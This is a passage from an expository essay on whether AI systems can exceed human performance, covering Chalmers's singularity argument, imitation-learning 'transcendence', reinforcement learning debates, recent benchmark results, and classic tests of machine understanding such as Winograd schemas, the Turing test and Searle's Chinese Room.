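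Guerzhoy interprets LeCun's argument as a claim about what a network can *learn* from text. A large enough network can represent almost any model of the world, so the difficulty must lie in finding one. The evidence on this is mixed. In 2022 researchers trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could then read the state of the board from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. In 2024 other researchers trained a network on the turns taken by New York taxis. It gave excellent directions, but the map implied by its answers contained streets that do not exist, and it did much worse when closures forced a detour.

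LeCun has been too pessimistic about at least one case. In a 2022 interview he described an object on a table that moves when someone pushes the table. He thought that no text explained this and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Within a year or so, language models could correctly say what happens to the object. This doesn't refute his general view, because describing how an object on a table moves is much easier than physically clearing the table.

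Developers now train models on images and sound as well as text, and have them practise on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. LeCun's argument about text is weaker against these systems, though he could still say that they learn too little about the consequences of physical action. If he is right, language models may never match people at everything people do, particularly in the physical world. But a machine with a poor model of how cups and tables behave could still exceed people at mathematics, because a mathematician can write down a complete proof and a computer can check it.

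## From matching human performance to exceeding it

A network that learns from people's labels can score no better than perfect agreement with those labels. If every method of building intelligent machines worked this way, machines could match people at cognitive tasks but never exceed them. Anyone who expects machines to go further needs a reason to think that whatever brings them to human level can also take them past it.

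### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tries to supply that reason. He calls a machine AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ if it is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. **Equivalence.** There will be AI.
2. **Extension.** If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
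3. **Amplification.** If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

Chalmers uses "soon" to mean within decades, and he allows centuries for the first step. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to build them. He measures intelligence by behaviour, so his conclusion doesn't depend on whether the machines really think.

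The extension premise concerns the step from human-level AI to AI that exceeds human intelligence (AI+), while the amplification premise concerns how far past people machines can go. Chalmers supports extension with the *extendible method*, a way of creating intelligence that people can easily improve to produce greater intelligence. If AI comes from such a method, people will soon improve the method and get AI+. Biological reproduction regularly produces human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible, since improving how people have sex would not make their children more intelligent.

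Brain emulation may not be extendible either. *Everything and More* describes the goal of emulation as a software model of a person's mind, which people could store and load onto new hardware. Improving an already accurate model only makes it a closer copy of the same person. Chalmers thinks emulation would still help indirectly, because people could run the copy on faster computers, alter it, or experiment on it to learn how the brain works. He expects machine learning, artificial evolution and hand-written programs to be extendible, because people can usually improve a working program or learning method.

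The improvement has to be larger than the word "extension" suggests, because AI need only equal an average person, while AI+ must beat the most intelligent one. In checkers this took decades, from Samuel's better-than-average program in the 1950s to Chinook, which in 1994 became the first program to win the world title. The last part of the improvement was much faster in Go, where AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol five months later.

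### Replies to Chalmers

In one of the 26 responses to Chalmers published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, the British AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued that people could design a system more intelligent than themselves only if they fully understood themselves and had a finished theory of human psychology. Chalmers answers in *The Singularity: A Reply* that people could emulate a brain by brute force and work out the theory afterwards. He adds that machine learning and artificial evolution might take a route quite unlike human intelligence, so their makers would not need to know how they themselves think. This is a good reply to Aleksander's general claim, and AlphaGo Zero illustrates it for one game.

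Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. According to Awret's *Introduction* (2012), McDermott also doubted whether people could keep extending even the hardware, because breakthroughs in hardware design are discontinuous and unpredictable. Chalmers replies that he needs only a small, finite amount of extendibility to get from AI to AI+. His reply is logically correct, but checkers shows that a "small" extension may still take thirty years of work, and a method could stop improving somewhere in the middle of the human range.

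A teacher in the audience at Berkeley offered Chalmers a parody of his argument. In the parody, people train a superteacher who is better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, the superteacher could train an even better one, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this. Colleges can train ordinary teachers, but there is no simple way to extend their methods to produce a superteacher, and a pupil's brain limits what even the best teacher can achieve. Chalmers's argument works only if AI design differs in these respects, which he thinks it may.

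The philosopher Jesse Prinz objected that if superintelligent machines are likely, they will run so many simulations of people that we are probably simulated ourselves, and our creators will probably destroy us before we build anything that threatens them. He added that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might end humanity first. Chalmers answers that the creators would leave most simulations to run unobserved, as scientists do with theirs, and would have little reason to interfere. He accepts that a catastrophe could prevent AI+, which is why he restricted his conclusion to a world without defeaters. Prinz's objection is therefore about whether people will survive long enough to build such machines, and it gives no reason to think that the methods stop at the human level.

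### Walsh and the limits of the builders

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, is sceptical about a later stage, in which a machine becomes intelligent enough to redesign itself and sets off runaway improvement. In an extract from his book *2062* published by Scroll.in, he argues that this tipping point is probably not below the human level, because otherwise people could simulate such a machine today and start the process. He says it might be well above the human level, in which case we "might not be smart enough to build such machines".

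The first step of this argument is weak, because nobody can yet simulate many of the levels of intelligence below ours, including a dog's. The second step could be right, but it assumes that builders must be clever enough to design the machine. Samuel was not a good enough checkers player to choose his program's weights, but the program found them. Builders still need a method that can reach the required level and a test that works at that level, and either could fail before the tipping point.

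In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and doubted only that exponential growth would follow. Yampolskiy (2017) notes this distinction in his reply, *The Singularity May Be Near*. One of Walsh's reasons for doubt is diminishing returns. If each generation of machines improves by only half as much as the one before, the total improvement has a limit however many generations there are. Chalmers considers a similar case, in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Together, these gains would leave machines about 21% above where they started.

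Chalmers's argument for AI++ requires returns that don't diminish like this. But a machine that started at the level of the most intelligent person and improved by 21% would still exceed everyone on the scale used to measure that gain. Diminishing returns would prevent machines from exceeding people only if they set in early enough, and neither Walsh nor Chalmers has a way to calculate when they would set in.

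### Speed, memory and copies

Machines might also gain an advantage by thinking faster than people, even if they don't think any better. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites an estimate by Nick Bostrom that an artificial general intelligence could think up to a million times faster than a person. At that speed, five years of a person's thought would take less than three minutes.

Walsh replies that a dog that thought faster still would not play chess, but would only have the same kinds of thoughts more quickly. This is a good argument against the view that faster chips are sufficient for intelligence. It is less persuasive about a machine that already matches people, because a mathematician who can't solve a problem in an afternoon may well solve it in ten years. Chalmers imagines a machine that does in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of scientists did in five years,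 and argues that it would be far beyond us even if its reasoning methods were no better than ours.

Faster thought doesn't speed up everything, though. Much of the Manhattan Project's effort went into building enormous factories to separate uranium and make plutonium, and its scientists could not have shortened this work much by thinking a million times faster. Speed helps most in mathematics and programming, where the work happens inside a computer, and least where someone has to wait for a crop to grow or a patient to recover.

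*Extensibility argument for greater than human intelligence* summarises further advantages that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon say a human-level machine would have. People could give it more computing power, let its parts communicate faster, edit it and copy it. Copying is perhaps the most important of these. Training a surgeon takes over a decade, and a second surgeon needs the same training. Once developers have trained a network, they can copy its weights exactly and run a thousand copies the next day. The copies would do more work than one person could, but they would all tend to make the same mistakes, so consulting them would not provide a thousand independent opinions.

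Memory gives machines an advantage in breadth of knowledge. No doctor has read more than a tiny fraction of the medical literature, whereas a language model's training text can include most of it. But if the model only learns to continue text as its writers would have, it may seem that it would answer any particular question no better than the people who wrote about it.

### Whether imitation stops at the human level

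A machine that imitates many people at once can sometimes do better than any of them. Suppose that 11 judges answer yes-or-no questions independently, and each is right 60% of the time. The probability that at least six of them are right is the sum of

(11 choose *k*) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ

for every *k* from 6 to 11, which comes to about 75%. With 101 such judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The improvement depends on the judges making different mistakes. If all 11 learned the same errors from the same textbook, the majority would be right only 60% of the time. And if each judge was right only 40% of the time, independent voting would make matters worse, since the majority of 11 would be right about 25% of the time.

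Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, looked for this effect in chess. They trained three networks to predict the next move from written records of games on the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or showing them a board. The networks learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. Each network then played against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at several of its weaker settings. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

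This worked only when the networks played at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how they choose moves. At a temperature of 1, a network picks each move about as often as the players in its training data would, so it reproduces their blunders too. Near 0, it almost always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability. If most players at this level find the right move in a position and the rest blunder in different ways, the most probable move is the right one. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their simplified model, a network cannot beat the best player it learned from without lowering the temperature, because the average of several players' results is never higher than the best player's. They also prove that a network trained on a single player can beat that player if the player's mistakes are random.

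The third network did not exceed the 1500-rated players it learned from, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of variety in its training data. A rating of 1500 is only what Lichess gives new players. The experiment therefore showed that a network can exceed the players it imitates, but not that it can exceed strong players. A vote among the recorded players would not produce a brilliant move that none of them ever found.

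In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two further ways for a model to exceed the people it imitates, and they test all three with invented facts. They took a large network of facts about people and places, replaced the names with fictional ones so that the model could not have learned them beforehand, and created simulated experts who each believed some true facts and some false ones. In one experiment, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, but a model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Most of the experts were wrong about most facts, but their wrong answers were scattered over many alternatives, while about 20 of the 100 gave the correct one.

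People who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, but a model that imitates human writing can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so the model tends to imitate lawyers on law and, for the same reason, cryptographers on cryptography. It can then do better across both subjects than either a lawyer or a cryptographer. This is how a chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well, though it may be no better than a specialist on each subject.

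The third way is to combine knowledge that no single person has put together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers described how fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while others described poor blood flow in Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which the fingers turn cold and numb. Hardly anyone had read both sets of papers. Without any new observations, Swanson proposed a hypothesis that was missing from the literature, that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. A clinical trial later supported him for some patients. A model that has learned from both sets of papers could in principle do the same for thousands of such pairs, although someone would still have to run the trials.

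Imitation limits a model much less when the model can combine facts, but combining facts doesn't correct an error that nearly everyone shares. A language model trained on the medical books of 1750 would have recommended bleeding, and averaging over more doctors would have made it more confident. To find out that bleeding did harm, it would have needed records of which patients recovered.

### Learning from results

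In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye from more than 280,000 patients. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, the network could pick out the man's about 97% of the time. Eye doctors had not known that these photographs contained information about a patient's sex. The network could learn this because its labels came from patients' records rather than from doctors' judgements of the photographs.

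AlphaGo Zero learned from results too, and developers have since applied the same idea to language models. They begin with a *base model*, which has learned to predict text, and train it further by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from rewards. For checkable tasks such as mathematics and programming, this works roughly as follows:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem.
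2. A program checks each attempt, by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code on a set of tests. It gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The training method adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more probable and the failures less so.
4. The process repeats with more problems.

Nobody has to show the model how to solve a problem, so it can learn a method that no person uses. But it can learn only from its own attempts. If it never solves a problem, every attempt gets a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing about how to solve it.

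This led to a dispute in 2025 about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training by counting how many problems each could solve in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, it solves it at least once in *k* attempts with probability

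1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.02, this is 2% for one attempt but about 92% for 128.

Yue and colleagues found that the trained models did better than the base models with one or a few attempts per problem, but that the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, the base version of a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than the trained version at 128 attempts. To see how this can happen, suppose that a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and that training raises its success rate on one to 90% but reduces the other to zero. With one attempt per problem, training raises the average score from 2% to 45%. With 128 attempts, training lowers it from about 92% to 50%.

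A model that makes enough guesses might reach the right answer by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning for some of the hardest problems. On one set of school mathematics problems, the base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hard questions it had answered correctly, and the trained model to 23 of 25. They concluded that, with the training methods of the time, the trained models' abilities came from the base model and did not go beyond it. They thought that training on a larger scale, or on tasks with many steps, might do more.

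Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported a different result the same year in *ProRL* (2025). After unusually long training on a wide range of tasks, their model solved some problems that its base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model, if developers control which problems it is trained on and when.

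The disagreement is partly about what counts as having an ability. Yue and colleagues admit that with an astronomical number of attempts, even a program that typed at random would produce a correct solution, but nobody would say that it could do mathematics. Reliability also matters more as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises this to 99.9% per step, the model completes the task 90% of the time. It can now do a task that it practically never completed before, even if the training could be described as merely sharpening what it could already do at each step.

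Whether a machine exceeds people also depends less on where its ability came from than on whether its answers are new. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a computer program, a second program scores each result, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. One of its tasks was to find a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method for two-by-two matrices that takes 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the four-by-four case in 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, which engineers use to describe waves.

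The saving is small, and mathematicians had already found methods that do better on extremely large matrices. But many able people had worked on such problems for half a century without finding a method that uses 48 multiplications and, like Strassen's, can be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve's language models had learned from human text, so this is a clear case of a system that began by imitating people and then exceeded them on one task. It could do so because anyone can check a multiplication method with algebra, however hard it was to find.

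### Results in 2026

The strongest evidence of this kind has since come from mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems that mathematicians wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 contains the hardest of them. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, a September 2026 report by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, the best system solved about 5% of Tier 4 when the tier was released in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% about fourteen months later. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected many of the problems in the meantime and reduced their number from 50 to 43, but these corrections could account for only a small part of the difference.

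The people who wrote these problems knew the answers, so a machine with a perfect score has matched each author on that author's own problem. Few if any mathematicians could solve all 43, so the machine has a wider range than nearly any individual mathematician, but the test can't show whether it can solve problems that no mathematician has solved.

Open problems can show whether machines exceed human performance. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model that it had not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. For those, a reader mainly has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant and that the result is worth having. OpenAI warns that the manuscripts without such proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians have had almost no time to examine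 them. If a modest share of the results are correct and new, machines can already find proofs that people had not found. That would not show that they are better than people at mathematics as a whole, which also includes choosing the problems and inventing useful concepts.

There is also evidence from persuasion, a task very unlike mathematics. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These comparisons are unusually strong because they are with experts rather than average people. Success at persuasion can't be checked by formal proof, but researchers can easily measure it by asking people's opinions before and after a conversation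 or by counting the money donated.

Machines have done worse at research whose quality is harder to measure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The systems, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues got a similar outcome when they repeated one case with an OpenAI model.

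Two cases are too few to establish how often this happens, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. Still, the result is consistent with the importance of a good test. A program can check whether code runs, so developers can train a model on millions of examples checked this way. Whether an experiment answers an interesting question is a matter of judgement, and experienced researchers often disagree about it. Training on their judgements brings back the limits of imitation, which developers could avoid only by waiting to see which research turns out to be useful.

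### AI research done by AI

If machines could do AI research well, they might extend the method that produced them. Walsh calls the ability to improve one's own learning *meta-intelligence*, and argues that it differs from being good at a task. His example is Deep Speech 2, a Baidu system that learned to transcribe Mandarin better than people. Getting better at transcription did not improve how it learns, and it still takes as long to learn Mandarin as it ever did. People made the improvements to deep learning by thinking hard about it.

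That is no longer entirely true. AlphaEvolve, which runs on Google's Gemini models, found a faster way to do one of the calculations used to train such models, and this shortened their training by about 1%. The system improved the process that made it, but the improvement was very small. It would take 69 improvements of that size to halve the training time, and each would probably be harder to find than the last.

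In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and the figure is not an independent measurement, because Anthropic used its own models to decide how much of the work Claude was leading. Anthropic has also found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

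These two findings are compatible. Suppose machines did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed. The work would then take 74% as long, so progress would be about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, machines would have to do half of the work instantly. To make it ten times as fast, they would have to do 90%, including whatever people now find hardest to hand over. A shortage of computers for running experiments would slow progress further, however quickly machines designed the experiments.

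Chalmers's extension premise doesn't require machines to do this research, because people can extend the method themselves, as they did when they added practice on checkable tasks to the imitation of text. But they can keep doing this only if they find usable tests for the remaining tasks, and a machine that excels at passing tests may not help much in deciding what the tests should be.

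## What a high score shows about cognition

A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any person, but hardly anybody would call it a better thinker. People do call a mathematician a better thinker for finding a proof that nobody else could find. Both outperform everyone else at their task, so performance alone can't explain why people judge them differently. One explanation is that only the mathematician's ability extends to many other problems. Researchers have therefore looked for tasks that require a broad understanding of the world to do well, so that a high score would be enough to show that understanding.

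### Tasks that seemed to require understanding

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work out the meaning of "pen" in a now famous example: Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that "pen" means a playpen, because a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen.

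His colleagues suggested giving the machine the knowledge it lacked. He answered that this would require a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People also know endless facts they have never stored. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

Current language models translate the passage correctly. Their training data probably includes discussions of it, but they also handle new examples of the same kind. So Bar-Hillel was wrong either about whether a machine can acquire the relevant knowledge about sizes or about whether it needs that knowledge to choose the right meaning. A correct translation doesn't show which of these he got wrong.

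The computer scientist Hector Levesque tried to design a test that a machine could not pass without the knowledge. As Kocijan, Davis and colleagues recount in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), he proposed in 2010 to use pairs of sentences that differ by only a word or two. He called them Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example. The best-known pair is:

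- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" means the trophy in one sentence and the suitcase in the other. A program that always picked the first noun would be right about one sentence in each pair, so it would score about 50% on a test that used one sentence from each pair at random. Levesque also ruled out pairs that a program could solve by word association. For example, "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" doesn't qualify, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

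In a 2016 competition, the best of six programs scored 58% on similar pronoun problems. The best score on the standard set of 273 sentences reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November, which *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) describes as human-like. The successful systems were language models that had also been trained on many similar problems, and nobody had given them rules about objects such as trophies or suitcases.

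Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who developed the challenge with Levesque, join their co-authors in denying that these systems achieved common sense. They cite experiments in which scores fell considerably after other researchers tightened the scoring and corrected for leftover clues and for overlap with the training text. They also argue that common sense has many uses. Anyone who knows that a large object won't fit into a small container can use that fact to follow a story, load a van or program a robot, but a network trained on pronouns may be able to use it only to choose a noun. Kocijan and colleagues admit that they had assumed machines would need common sense for these sentences because people use it.

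Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in February 2011, before any machine had met the standard, that clever engineers would solve the challenge without solving the problem of understanding. This weakens the objection that Davis and his colleagues changed the standard once a machine had met it. A better objection is that their argument is out of date. They suggested that better tests might ask a machine to answer questions about a long document in its own words, or to carry out a new task from verbal instructions, and language models now do both every day. These models still make some mistakes that no adult would make, but a model that can use the same fact in a story, a packing plan and a computer program has much of the range that the earlier systems lacked.

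Some researchers had also wanted machines to explain their answers, but explanations would have been hard to score and might have been as unreliable as the reasons the stocking shoppers gave.

### Turing's test and Block's table

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. In the usual modern version, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person.

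Machines have now done much better than that. According to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, judges in a 2025 study there mistook the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Guessing would have produced that mistake about half the time, so GPT-4.5 seemed more human to the judges than the people did. The test evidently measures how closely a machine matches judges' expectations of how a person sounds, which is only loosely related to thinking.

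Turing's imitation game is also a poor way to find out whether machines exceed people. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about thirty seconds, the answer is 105,621, which is 100 too low. A machine that gave the right answer instantly would reveal itself, so to pass it must hide any ability that people lack. Turing accepted that a machine might fail because it thinks very differently from a person, but he thought this would not matter if some machine passed anyway.

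In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that even perfect answers would not make a machine intelligent. Suppose programmers list every conversation people could type in an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next sentence. It can reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply.

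The list would be absurdly long. Block started from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words and supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replied that this didn't matter, because he was attacking a definition. If it is logically possible for an unintelligent machine to give perfect answers, then intelligence can't simply be the capacity to give them.

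Block is right about the definition, but his table is too large to build, so any real machine that gives good answers to an hour of unforeseen questions must work some other way. A language model with a trillion weights has room for only a tiny fraction of the list. It must produce most of its replies by some more general method, just as a cash register adds numbers instead of looking up the total. Block did not require machines to think as people do. He would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours, as long as they didn't work like the table.

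In another of his examples, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, and so plays brilliant chess without any skill. Similarly, if a model's training text included a test's answers, its score partly reflects the ability of whoever solved the problems first.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but he attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If he is right, a broader test of behaviour might still identify intelligence without an examination of those processes.

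### Searle's Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that no program, however it worked inside, could understand anything merely by running. He imagined himself in a room where people pass in questions written in Chinese, a language he does not know. He identifies the characters by their shapes, follows a rule book in English, and passes out other characters that answer the questions as well as a native speaker would. He would still understand neither the questions nor the answers. A computer also manipulates symbols by their form alone, so Searle concluded that it would not understand them either.

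The most common response to Searle's Chinese room argument, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the system. He does not understand Chinese, but the whole system, including the rule book and notes, might, just as a brain can understand English although none of its neurons does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two systems, one of which understands Chinese without his knowing it.

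Others suggest putting the program in a robot with cameras and arms, so that its symbol for "hamburger" has some connection to hamburgers. Searle replied that the cameras' signals would only be more symbols for the man to shuffle. Others imagine a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle thought this simulation wouldn't produce understanding, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. But a simulated calculation is a real calculation, and his opponents think understanding is more like a calculation than a storm.

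The systems reply identifies a real gap in Searle's argument, because the man's ignorance doesn't imply that nothing in the room understands. But the reply doesn't show that anything in the room does understand. Searle assumes that the answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument puts no limit on performance. A machine without any understanding in his sense might still diagnose diseases better than every doctor. If he is right, it is wrong to assume that such performance amounts to cognition.

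### Consciousness

Searle's story is persuasive partly because readers imagine being the man and notice that nothing in his experience would feel like understanding Chinese. A machine's performance, even when superior, does not show whether it has any experience.

In people too, experience and performance can each occur without the other. Some people with damage to the visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their field of vision, yet can point to objects there far more accurately than chance. Newborn babies would fail almost any test of cognition, but few people doubt that they can feel pain.

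Scientists also have rival theories of consciousness that imply different conclusions about machines with the same behaviour. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when it is available to many specialised processes at once, which a computer program might be able to arrange. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical pattern of causes inside a system, and implies that an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs. A higher score in mathematics would not help anyone choose between these theories. Asking a language model about its experience would not help either, because it learned to talk about experience from text written by people who have it.

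### Fair comparisons

A test of what a machine can do may miss an ability the machine has or suggest one it lacks. Firestone draws on studies of babies and animals to propose three rules for comparing people with machines: place human limits on the machines, place machine limits on the people, and adapt the task where giving both the same one would be unfair.

His examples mostly concern image recognition. An attacker can make a network mistake a cat for a dog by changing the picture so slightly that nobody notices. The human eye blurs detail, and some of the changes are too small for a screen to display, so the mistake may not mean that networks see quite differently from us. One group of researchers put a model of the retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that still fooled the networks. These changes made the cat look like a dog to people as well, at least when they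 saw the picture only briefly.

Networks also label some meaningless patterns as familiar objects. One network labelled a pattern of grey bars and swirls a crossword puzzle, but it could only choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same kind of choice, the participants agreed with the networks more often than expected by chance.

Comparing people and networks on the same task can still be unfair. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but below a certain size their accuracy suddenly collapses. Networks' accuracy on the same patches declined gradually. Researchers concluded that people rely on distinct features and networks do not, but they had chosen the patches to suit people. When others chose patches to suit the networks, the networks' accuracy also collapsed suddenly.

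Some differences remain after these corrections. In one study, nine networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two simple shapes were the same. People needed six examples to learn one version of the task, while the best network had learned nothing useful from a million. Other networks have since learned to make such judgements, so the failure was a weakness of particular designs rather than of machines in general.

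Successes need the same scrutiny. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that classified skin cancers well in photographs, but relied partly on whether the picture contained a ruler, which photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include. A hospital could infer little from the system's accuracy about how it would perform on photographs without rulers. Firestone notes that programs have beaten expert video-game players while seeing the whole map at once and reacting faster than any human could. These programs do exceed people at the game, but their victories are weak evidence that they have better strategies.

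### Go programs that lose to strange play

Go programs have had no obvious advantage of this kind, since both players see the whole board, but their superiority still turned out to be fragile. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won over 97% of its games against a version that played far above the human level. The program played so oddly that amateurs could easily beat it, but its moves led KataGo into blunders that a competent person would avoid. A strong amateur then learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

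Researchers tried to fix the weakness by training Go programs on such positions, by repeatedly training attackers and defenders against each other, and by using a different type of network. In tests published in 2024, some of these defences worked against the original attack, but new attackers trained against the repaired programs still won most of their games.

This makes it hard to place players on a single scale. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo. KataGo still exceeds people at Go as people normally play it, and its losses to bizarre moves are no reason to stop using it to analyse ordinary games. But its high average score did not guarantee that it would play well against an opponent deliberately searching for its weaknesses. Someone relying on a machine to detect fraud, where opponents are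 always looking for weaknesses, should care more about its worst performance than its average.

The comparison is slightly unfair to KataGo, because researchers can play millions of games against a fixed copy of a program, but nobody has ever searched a grandmaster's play for weaknesses this way. People may have similar undiscovered blind spots. But after losing once or twice to a strange trick, a good human player usually sees what went wrong and stops falling for it.

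### Potemkin understanding

Marina Mancoridis and colleagues looked for a similar fragility in language models in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). An examiner can't ask a student everything about a concept, so she asks a few questions that people rarely answer correctly unless they understand it. These questions work because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. If language models misunderstand them in other ways, they can pass the same exam without understanding the concept.

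Mancoridis and colleagues tested several models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time but often failed to apply those they had defined. When the task was to decide whether something was an example of a concept, the average rate of such failures, called the "potemkin rate", was 0.55, on a scale where 1 means doing no better than guessing. One model correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, then completed such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't.

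The rate of 0.55 sounds worse than it is because it is relative to guessing. Guessing is wrong half the time on a yes-or-no question, so the models were wrong about 27% of the time. A more serious criticism is of the assumption that people who can state a concept can also apply it. Physics teachers have known since the 1980s that many students can state Newton's laws and still predict incorrectly how a ball will move. A psychologist who can define the sunk-cost fallacy may still sit through a bad film because she paid for the ticket. Cameron Buckner had warned in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) against judging machines by an inflated picture of human competence, a bias he called "anthropofabulation".

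The study is good evidence that a correct definition from a language model shouldn't count for much. It is weaker evidence that the models lacked the concepts, since they applied them correctly most of the time. Finding out whether they understood less than people would require testing people on the same definitions and exercises.

### How the method of testing changes the score

Even when everyone agrees on the task, the score can depend on decisions readers seldom see. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules by acting. People can solve all of them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026) reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that presents the environment to the model and carries out its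 moves. The lower score came from the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the material it can take into account at one time.

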